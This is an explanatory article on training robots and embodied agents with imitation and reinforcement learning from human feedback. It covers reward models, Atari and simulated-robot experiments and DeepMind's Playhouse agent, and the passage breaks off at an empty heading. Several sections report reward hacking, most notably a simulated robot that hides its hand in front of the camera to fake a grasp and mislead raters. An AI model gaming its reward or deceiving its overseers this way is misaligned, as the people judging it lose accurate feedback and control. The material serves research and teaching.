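# Aligning robots and other action-taking AI agents by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from feedback

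## The two-step recipe and what changes when the output is an action

An embodied agent is a program that controls a body, such as a robot arm, a walking machine, or a character in a simulated house or video game. Many developers now train these agents in the two steps that turned language models into assistants. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large amount of general data and train it further on examples of the behaviour people want. In the second, reinforcement learning from feedback, the model produces its own behaviour, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

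Researchers first used reinforcement learning from human feedback on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and applied it to text a few years later. They have since returned to robots with much larger models, but the method used for text needs adapting because a robot's movement changes the situation the robot faces next.

### Observations, actions and rewards

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat. Its observation is the room temperature, such as 65°F, and its action is to switch the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action from an observation, such as "on below 70°F, otherwise off". Its reward is a number that measures how well things are going, here 1 at each time step when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. How fast the room warms or cools is part of the environment,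 which the thermostat doesn't control. A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of one run, with each temperature and switch setting in order.

For a robot, the observation may combine camera images, joint angles and an instruction in English, the action is usually a list of numbers for the motors, and the policy is a neural network that may have billions of parameters. Reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards over a rollout. Often a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so early rewards count for more than late ones.

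### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation). Behavioural cloning treats the recording as ordinary supervised data: observation in, demonstrated action out. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give its simplest loss as the fraction of recorded moments at which the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator. A count of that kind does not change smoothly as the network's parameters change, so practitioners usually minimise the logarithmic loss instead:

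loss = average over all recorded steps of −log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o) is the probability that the policy π assigns to the demonstrated action a after observation o. If the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 80%, the loss at that step is 0.22. At 10%, the loss is 2.30. For continuous movements, engineers often use the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements as the loss.

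Supervised fine-tuning of a language model applies the same procedure to text. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

### Learning from comparisons

The classic example of the full recipe is InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of its language model GPT-3. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the answers, using a set of about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt in a set of 33,000. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each of which gives a little evidence about what people prefer.

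From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score r. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two behaviours with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring behaviour's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). Adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A reward model of this type can therefore rank behaviours but has no natural zero.

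The formula assumes that people's choices depend only on a single hidden score per item, plus some noise. The noise is considerable. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy.

Reinforcement learning then used a further 31,000 prompts, for which nobody had to write or rank anything. The model answered, the reward model scored the answer, and training raised this quantity:

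average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and the number β sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

The KL penalty guards against reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward while failing to do what the reward was meant to measure. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy under strong pressure to raise the score will find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. The risk grows as the policy's outputs move away from the kind the reward model was trained on, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the KL penalty keeps them close to that kind.

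The recipe worked well for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest version to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Newer language models are also trained with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for instance in mathematics, instead of a learned reward model. Lambert notes that many developers drop the KL penalty in this kind of training. For robots, the equivalent is a test of whether the task succeeded.

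### How the score changes the policy

Suppose a robot has to lift a mug, and its policy grasps from above 60% of the time and from the side 40% of the time. Grasping from above works in half of all attempts and grasping from the side in 90%. The reward is 1 for a lifted mug and 0 otherwise. (The numbers are invented.)

The value of a situation is the return to expect from it under the current policy. Here that is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The advantage of an action is how much better it does than that expectation:

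- grasp from above: 0.50 − 0.66 = −0.16
- grasp from the side: 0.90 − 0.66 = +0.24

The policy gradient turns advantages into a change of parameters:

change in parameters ∝ average of [advantage of a × ∇ log π(a | o)]

The term ∇ log π(a | o) is the direction to move the network's parameters to make action a more likely. A positive advantage moves them in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. If one parameter sets the log-odds of the side grasp, the average is 0.096, and an update with a step size of 1 raises the probability of the side grasp from 40% to about 42%. Expected success rises from 66% to just under 67%. Many such updates would bring the probability of the side grasp close to 100%.

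A KL penalty with β = 0.2 would stop the shift at about 83%. Here the reward is correct, so the penalty only lowers the success rate somewhat. If the 90% came from a faulty sensor that registers a tipped mug as lifted, the penalty would limit the harm from the incorrect reward.

A real agent has to estimate the 50% and the 90% from rollouts, commonly with a second network, the value function, that predicts the return from each situation. These estimates are noisy, especially when most rollouts receive no reward. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, therefore also limits how much one update can improve its objective by changing the probability of any action.

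### Why imitation falls short for agents

Training from feedback is simpler for language models because, as Lambert points out, an episode in the standard setting is one prompt and one complete answer. The answer doesn't affect the next prompt, and one score covers all of it, so there are no later rewards to discount. An agent with a body acts hundreds of times before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, and each action changes what it observes next.

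A cloned policy that acts ten times a second takes 500 steps in under a minute. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and mistakes are independent, it has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of completing all 500 steps without one. To do so half the time, it would need a mistake rate of roughly 0.14% per step.

The average run contains five slips, which is a problem because a slip usually spoils later steps too. Suppose a gripper nudges a cup into a position that no demonstration showed. The policy's 1% error rate held only for situations like those in the demonstrations, so its next action is unreliable and may take it even further from them.

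Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound on the damage, which goes back to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. The task has T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

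J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The bound contains T² because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps. With 500 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound is 2,500, five times the maximum possible for any run. It becomes informative only when ε falls below 1/T, which is 0.2% here.

Ross and colleagues also show that this upper bound is tight, meaning that some tasks do behave this way. They cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen that includes a formula for the expected number of mistakes. For 500 steps and a 1% error rate, the formula gives about 225 mistakes, compared with five if errors were independent.

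Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs the learner's policy, has the expert record what he would have done in each situation it reached, and retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. Suppose the expert could recover from any single wrong action at an extra cost of at most u. The excess cost then drops to uTε, with ε now measured on the situations the learner itself reaches. When u is small, the excess cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. A person who takes over from a robot mid-run supplies similar corrections.

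Researchers disagree about how serious compounding error is for modern systems. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic term to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake, yet proves that in the worst case, letting the learner query the expert does not help. Foster and colleagues show that with the logarithmic loss, the gap between plain cloning and the expert grows only linearly with task length, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's network can represent the expert's policy, and one set of parameters serves for all time steps. If the total reward of a run has a fixed ceiling, the gap does not grow with task length. In their experiments with a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap.

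Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such guarantees depend on matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. A learner can do that when it picks from a list of tokens, but some small error always remains when the action is a real number. They prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with task length, even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. In their simulation of a system built to be hard in this way, every learned policy eventually did worse than sending no commands.

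But some of the learned policies did much better than others. Plain cloning with a squared loss did badly. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, did better, and it improved again when it committed to chunks of four or eight actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) suggests that chunks help because they keep small errors from feeding back into the next decision. Its analysis also finds that adding a fixed amount of random noise to the expert's actions during recording can teach recovery well enough that there is no need to query the expert repeatedly.

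The exponential result is a worst case. Ordinary tasks can avoid it even when actions are continuous, as the two-legged walker shows. Neither side disputes that the data must show how to recover from mistakes. Demonstrators can include recoveries deliberately, while reinforcement learning gets them from the agent's own rollouts, where mistakes occur anyway. With reinforcement learning, the agent can also in principle outperform the demonstrator.

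### Four problems for every case

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, applied the two steps to a robot arm at a table. The policies were vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot commands. One policy had an average success rate of 27% over four tasks after fine-tuning on real demonstrations alone. Adding simulated demonstrations raised the rate to 46%, and reinforcement learning in a simulator then raised it to 66%. The experiment illustrates four difficulties that any project of this kind has to solve but that barely affect chatbot developers.

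**The action space differs from text.** The arm takes a seven-component command that shifts its hand relative to the hand's current position. A robot with wheels, legs or a second arm needs a different command, and *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) lists this mismatch among the main obstacles to moving a policy from one machine to another. The form of the output also affects the training method, because the policy gradient needs log π(a | o). A model that writes its actions as tokens supplies that number directly, but a flow-matching model, which turns random noise into a movement over several learned steps, does not. Shi and colleagues used one model of each kind and needed a different reinforcement-learning algorithm for each.

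**The reward is hard to specify.** The thermostat's reward fits in one line, but nobody knows how to write one that short for "put the cup down gently". Success or failure at the end of the task is easier to record, but that signal arrives late, and a robot that never succeeds learns nothing from it. It also ignores how the robot reached the result. If a camera only checks whether the table is clear, a robot that sweeps the dishes onto the floor gets the full reward. Comparisons by people or judgements by another model can cover what this signal misses, but they add another proxy that the policy can exploit.

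**Data needs bodies and time.** InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning needed computing time and no further human labels. Shi and colleagues collected between 20 and 50 successful demonstrations per task by teleoperation, then used software to turn them into 1,000 simulated ones. Practice on a physical robot is slower still, since someone has to put the objects back after every attempt and prevent accidents. Simulators avoid that expense but introduce the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy from a simulator meets real friction, lighting and materials. Where InstructGPT used a KL penalty, Shi and colleagues kept their policy anchored by continuing to train it on the real demonstrations throughout reinforcement learning:

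total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + β × imitation loss on real demonstrations

**Evaluation needs repeated trials.** A language model can answer thousands of test prompts overnight, whereas Shi and colleagues tested drawer opening with ten physical attempts in each of two sessions. With the weaker of their two models, the full method succeeded in seven of twenty attempts (35%), which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 57%. The same model without reinforcement learning never opened the drawer, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. They also tested only one trained copy of each policy, so we don't know how much the results would vary between training runs.

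### Alignment and competence

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it acts according to the user's intentions, both explicit ones, such as an instruction, and implicit ones, such as the wish that the model stay truthful and cause no harm. For agents, alignment covers doing the task the person asked for, doing it the way people want, and avoiding harm to people and things while doing it.

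Competence is the ability to bring about a result at all. A robot that drops a glass because its grip is unsteady lacks competence. If a robot can carry the glass slowly and its owner asked it to, but it rushes because its reward counted only finished deliveries, it is competent but misaligned. An arm that cannot open a drawer gives no evidence about whether it would leave the drawer shut on request. A success rate alone does not separate competence from alignment, because a failed trial may mean that the robot misunderstood the instruction, disregarded it, or understood it and fumbled. Greater competence does not make a robot aligned, and a robot that handles a kitchen knife more skillfully can do more harm if it hands the knife to the wrong person.

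Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with human values more broadly. Those preferences were also inconsistent. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the labellers prioritised helpfulness while producing training data but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If a robot obeys a harmful instruction, nobody has the chance to decide against acting, as a person reading a harmful answer does.

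## Learning a reward from human comparisons in Atari games and simulated bodies

The method behind InstructGPT began with video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it or write a formula for it. For example, no person can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a simulated one-legged robot, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

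*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes an earlier method, TAMER, in which a person watches the agent and rewards it directly. The agent chooses whichever action it predicts the person will reward most. Christiano and colleagues note that TAMER was used on much simpler tasks, which an agent can learn fairly quickly.

### Acting, asking and refitting

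The system has two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, and runs three processes at once:

1. The agent acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell".
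3. Supervised training refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The agent starts out acting at random, so unlike InstructGPT, it has no fine-tuned reference policy worth staying close to, and its training includes no KL penalty towards one.

The reward model scores single moments, while the person judges a whole clip. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the total score of each clip:

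R(clip) = r(o₁, a₁) + r(o₂, a₂) + … + r(o_k, a_k)

An Atari clip lasts 25 steps. If the model scores clip A 0.04 higher than clip B at every step, A leads by one point and the formula gives it a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious. That lowers the prediction to 71% and caps all predictions at 95%. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". The comparisons don't show which moment made a clip better, so the model has to infer that from many of them, by giving higher scores to the kinds of moment that keep appearing in preferred clips.

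Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and used their average as the reward. To avoid wasting people's time on uninformative pairs, they drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models disagreed most. Suppose the models estimate the chance that a person prefers clip A at 90%, 50% and 10%. At least two of them are badly off, and a person's answer helps to correct them. If all three estimates are 50%, the average is the same, but the models agree that the clips are about equally good, so there is less to learn from asking.

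Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this may happen because a pair can be informative for the reward model as a whole but of little use to the current policy, for example when it shows behaviour the agent no longer produces. They got substantially more out of each comparison by choosing pairs that matched the current policy.

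### Results against the true reward

Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function: eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Christiano and colleagues hid this reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance. To hide it, they blanked out the score on the Atari screen and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, since the agent could have learned from an early ending that falling is bad.

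Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. As a check, Christiano and colleagues repeated the experiments with labels from a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

On the robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as labels computed from the true reward to equally efficient, except on one task, where they did better. For that task, contractors had been asked to prefer clips in which a four-legged robot stood upright, which turned out to be more useful than the small bonus for standing in the true reward. With 1,400 computed labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

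The Atari games were harder. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons per game. With 3,300 computed labels, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Breakout or Space Invaders. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than the one trained on the true reward. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom gets any reward, whereas the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking.

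These comparisons are less precise than they look because each human-label result comes from a single run. One of the paper's authors also supplied the labels for two of the robotics tasks. Matthew Rahtz reproduced the method independently and reported in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* that settings that had worked on his simplest task succeeded in only one of three repeats. The project took him about eight months and $850 of computing.

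The backflip task had no true reward to hide from the agent. The agent learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took the researchers less than an hour. During that time it gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. It worked, but they found the flip much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. They were judging their own videos, and without a true reward they had no other way to score the result. The same procedure taught a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg (800 comparisons) and an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars instead of passing them (about 1,300).

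### Demonstrations before preferences

Comparisons are useful only if the agent sometimes does something worth preferring. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where a random player almost never scores, nearly every pair of early clips is a tie. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) therefore started with imitation. An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent learned to copy them. The first 500 comparisons used clips of this imitator. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on the learned reward while the researchers collected more comparisons, up to 6,800 in total. They picked the pairs at random, because choosing them by disagreement between reward models had not improved results.

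The agent also kept training on the demonstrations throughout, much as Shi and colleagues later used real demonstrations to constrain their robot arm's training. In some runs, the researchers also paired clips of the expert from the demonstrations with clips of the imitator and automatically labelled the expert's as better.

The table gives average game scores with the full number of labels. The scores for demonstrations combined with preferences come from runs that included the automatic labels. The last column is for an agent that had the demonstrations and the true reward.

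| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
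| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in the four games that are hard to explore: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped a good deal.

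In Enduro, the demonstrations lowered the agent's performance because the expert played badly and the agent kept imitating that play. In Breakout, the expert never used the trick of tunnelling the ball behind the wall, so labels that automatically favoured the expert also lowered the agent's score.

Adding preferences to imitation beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. The clear exception was Private Eye, where imitation is hard to improve on and preference learning made the agent much worse unless the automatic labels were included. Another weakness is that comparisons record which clip is better but not by how much, and in Seaquest the reward model never learned that bringing divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting fish.

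### Why feedback has to keep pace with the policy

If a reward model overrates some behaviour, people can correct the error only when they see clips of that behaviour, and the agent may not behave that way until late in training.

Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, explain that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback ends, so the reward model has to estimate rewards for situations that nobody has judged, and its estimates can be too high.

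Ibarz and colleagues froze the finished reward model from their best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than an agent trained alongside its reward model, even though it had a fully trained reward model from its first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues attribute these failures partly to timing. The learned reward tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps but only loosely over 25, and in some games an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. When labelling continued during training, they saw similar drops in score, but only temporary ones.

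A reward model can train one agent well and then fail to train a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this failure with a simulated running robot and computed labels. The researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training made the original agent better and the new agents worse. It also meant that most of the labelled clips showed good running, and the researchers suspect that the reward model therefore gave little useful guidance to a new agent that could not yet run. They argue that a method with this flaw has learned a policy and not really a reward. Averaging five reward models removed the failures in a small two-room world, but they caution that this may not work at larger scale.

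A frozen reward model can sometimes work. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes tests of frozen models fitted to observed rewards instead of comparisons. They were good enough where the model already captured the true reward, and led to reward hacking where it did not. Without a true reward to check against, a developer can't easily tell which case applies. Good performance by the first agent trained on the reward is not sufficient evidence, so anyone reusing a learned reward on a new robot should expect to collect new comparisons.

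### Errors that more feedback does not fix

Continued labelling corrects the reward model only if the labels are right. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the computed labels with contractors' judgements, performance was similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were wrong, which mattered mainly in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also penalised deaths in that game, which don't affect the game score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and making an easy hit on the restart.

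OpenAI's post describes a more troubling case, in which people judged videos of a simulated robot being trained to grasp an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People mistook this for grasping and preferred these clips. The reward model correctly learned their mistaken preference, and the policy maximised the resulting reward. DeepMind (2020) cites the case as an example of inaccurate human feedback leading to an inaccurate reward model.

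More comparisons from the same camera would only have strengthened the false grasp. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. An agent can learn to fake a grasp without any concept of deceiving people if a fake grasp is easier to find than a real one and earns the same approval.

### Comparable clips and cheap resets

The clips that people compared usually began in different situations, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume they could reset the agent to a chosen state. One clip may show a robot that has just fallen and another a robot in full stride. InstructGPT's labellers, by contrast, ranked complete answers to the same prompt. For Atari, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened in the clip.

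Even then, adding up scores can misrepresent what people prefer. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a door. A clip of two steps towards the door and a clip of two steps away from it both total −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, though most people would choose the one where the robot gets closer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives a similar example, also with two clips that total −2 each. It discusses the alternative that people judge by regret, which is how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available.

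According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), summed reward and regret predict the same human choices if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, and the environment has no randomness. Two answers to one prompt meet those conditions, but clips from the middle of different runs generally do not. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that regret fits human choices better. Summed reward is still attractive, though, because it is simpler to learn and much research already builds on it.

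Comparing also requires a person to watch two clips for every answer, which *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) gives as a reason to rate trajectories one at a time instead. Marking good and bad moments within a single episode, as researchers later did in a simulated house, avoids the need for matching clips.

The other assumption is that failure has no consequences. An Atari run of 50 million steps is about 39 days of continuous play at 15 steps a second, and the game restarts instantly after every loss. The simulated robot's 70 hours of backflip practice ran much faster than real time, and no one had to pick the robot up when it fell. With a physical robot, practice can take far more human time than the hour spent choosing between clips.

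## Human feedback on agents that follow spoken requests in a simulated house

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) trained an agent to handle requests such as putting a cup down nearby, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning from human judgements. This is an early full example of the two-step method for an agent with a body. Such requests have no equivalent of an Atari game's score, which researchers can hide during training and use afterwards to check the agent. People can phrase and carry out the cup request in many ways, and they may disagree about what counts as near.

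The agent's body is a virtual robot in the Playhouse, a simulated home whose rooms, furniture and toys change with every episode. One player, the setter, makes requests and asks questions, and a second, the solver, carries them out or answers. Setters typed their requests and questions into a chat window rather than speaking them. Some setters could ask for anything, while others made up a specific request from a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to hand them something. An episode lasted five minutes and usually contained three to five requests.

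*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes how DeepMind later extended instruction-following to many 3D worlds, including commercial video games.

### Imitation before feedback

The project's first paper, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), gives the same reason for starting with imitation as the Atari work did. An agent that almost never succeeds gives people too little to judge. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a person has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success. Comparing failures would help somewhat, but according to the paper, progress from random behaviour would probably still be slow and need a great deal of human labelling.

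The team therefore began with behavioural cloning. For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), pairs of people played setter and solver for a total of 2.94 years of game time, and the agent learned to predict the solver's actions. It receives the chat text and an image of only 96 by 72 pixels, and it outputs words and commands to move, look around, grab, rotate, push and pull. It gets a new image 3.75 times a second and responds to each with eight consecutive sets of movement commands, a form of action chunk. An extra loss trained it to tell whether an image and a piece of text came from the same episode, which helped it connect words with images.

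People who played with the cloned agent, without trying to make it fail, rated over 70% of interactions successful, about 75% of the rate for human solvers. The agent could also learn new skills quickly. At first it could not follow a request to clear a table or shelf, but it did so almost perfectly after training on about an hour of demonstrations.

Human players did nothing for much of each episode, and the cloning loss gives a moment of standing still the same weight as the moment of grasping the right object. The loss also does not favour skilful demonstrations over clumsy ones. Collecting more data does not fix these problems.

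### Takeovers and marks

Next, people played setter with the cloned agent as solver. In some of these episodes, a second person watched from the agent's viewpoint. When the agent clearly failed, this person took over, finished the task and handed control back. The software recorded the person's actions in the agent's memory as if they were the agent's own, so that the agent could resume without a gap.

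This arrangement, known as shared control, records the agent's mistakes and how a human corrected them, much like the corrections in DAgger. But the Interactive Agents Team used only episodes between two humans for behavioural cloning, so the corrections influenced the agent mainly through the reward model.

To collect feedback, the team built a tool that let raters scroll back and forth through a recorded episode, with the video and dialogue side by side. Raters clicked on any moment when the solver made progress towards the current request or moved away from it. They placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, an average of 14 per episode. At five minutes each, the episodes add up to about three and a half years of play. Most episodes had only one rater.

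The instructions to raters used the example of putting an orange duck on a bedroom shelf. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf each deserved a positive mark. Picking up something else, wandering into another room or knocking over other objects deserved a negative one. Not knocking things over is an implicit wish, since the setter never states it. Raters could also mark speech, so asking a relevant question about which of two balls the setter meant counted as progress. But raters watched the video from the solver's viewpoint, so they could easily miss anything it knocked over while facing the other way.

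### Comparing moments within one episode

Christiano and colleagues had asked people to choose between two clips. This is harder in the Playhouse, where two episodes usually differ in the house, the conversation and the tasks. If one solver counts candles and another stacks books, it is hard to say which did better. The Playhouse team considered asking people to repeat the same interaction from the same starting point, but long interactions soon diverge even then.

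The team instead compared earlier and later moments of the same episode, using what it calls the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model. A network reads everything the solver has seen and heard up to time t and puts out a single number, the utility U(x≤t), which estimates how well things are going. A positive mark between two moments counts as a preference for the later one, and a negative mark counts as a preference for the earlier one. For moments t₁ and t₂, with t₁ before t₂, the loss is:

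- only positive marks in between: −log σ(U(x≤t₂) − U(x≤t₁))
- only negative marks in between: −log σ(U(x≤t₁) − U(x≤t₂))
- no marks in between: C × (U(x≤t₂) − U(x≤t₁))²

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The constant C sets the weight of the third case. Training skips pairs with both positive and negative marks between them.

Suppose the solver gets a positive mark for picking up the duck at 20 seconds and a negative mark for dropping it at 30 seconds. Only the positive mark falls between 10 and 25 seconds. If the network gives those two moments the same utility, the loss is 0.69. If it scores the later moment one point higher, the loss falls to 0.31. Only the negative mark falls between 25 and 35 seconds, so training pushes the later utility down. Both marks fall between 10 and 35 seconds, so training ignores that pair. No rater marked anything between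 5 and 15 seconds, and the squared term keeps the utility flat there.

Both members of each pair come from the same episode, so only changes in utility within an episode carry information. A utility of 3 in one episode and 1 in another doesn't mean that the first went better. The marks also don't record how much progress the solver made, because entering the right room and finishing the whole task each get one click.

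The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, with an extra output for the utility. The team initialised it from the cloned agent and kept training it on imitation and on matching text to images, because both tasks improved its estimates.

The team also trained the reward model on synthetic negatives, which are artificial examples of bad behaviour. In about a third of the episodes, a program replaced either the setter's request with one from another episode or the solver's words with an unrelated utterance. For example, a video of a solver neatly lifting a duck might be paired with a request to count the pillows, and training would treat the behaviour as wrong. Without such examples, a reward model might learn that a neat grasp is good whatever the setter asked for. The team reports that a swapped request rarely fits the video by chance.

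In one test, the team replaced a solver's correct answers with wrong ones and reran the reward model on the same episode. The rewards turned negative, but less so for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones.

### Rewarding changes in utility

The reward for each step is the change in utility:

r_t = U(x_{t+1}) − U(x_t)

Suppose the utility starts at 0, rises to 0.5 as the solver approaches the duck and to 1.5 when it picks the duck up, falls to 0.7 when it drops the duck, and reaches 2.0 when the duck is on the shelf. The four rewards are +0.5, +1.0, −0.8 and +1.3. They add up to 2.0, the final utility minus the initial one, because every utility in between is added once and subtracted once.

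Rewarding changes in utility removes one opportunity for reward hacking. If picking up the duck raises the utility by one point and dropping it lowers the utility by one point, an agent that does both ten times earns zero in total. The team also tried a reward model that predicted the raters' marks directly and gave a reward of +1 or −1 for each. With that model, ten pick-ups would earn ten points if it failed to detect the drops. Agents trained with it did better than the cloned agent but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility, although the experiment doesn't show whether such loops were the reason.

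The cancellation does not help when the utility is wrong. In OpenAI's grasping experiment, a hand in front of the camera fooled people into thinking a grasp had succeeded. If the Playhouse reward model made the same mistake at the end of an episode, the agent would receive the full reward for it. The utility also depends on the whole history, not just on where things are now, so a network could assign a higher utility the second time the agent holds the duck than the first. The agent would then gain reward from the loop.

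The sum is not exact either, because the team trained with a discount factor of 0.96. A point gained now and lost 25 steps later leaves a net gain of 0.64, since 0.96^25 is about 0.36. Discounting therefore makes an early gain attractive even when it leads to an equal loss later. It doesn't make it worthwhile to drop the duck just to pick it up again, because the loss comes before the second gain.

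### Practice with recorded setters

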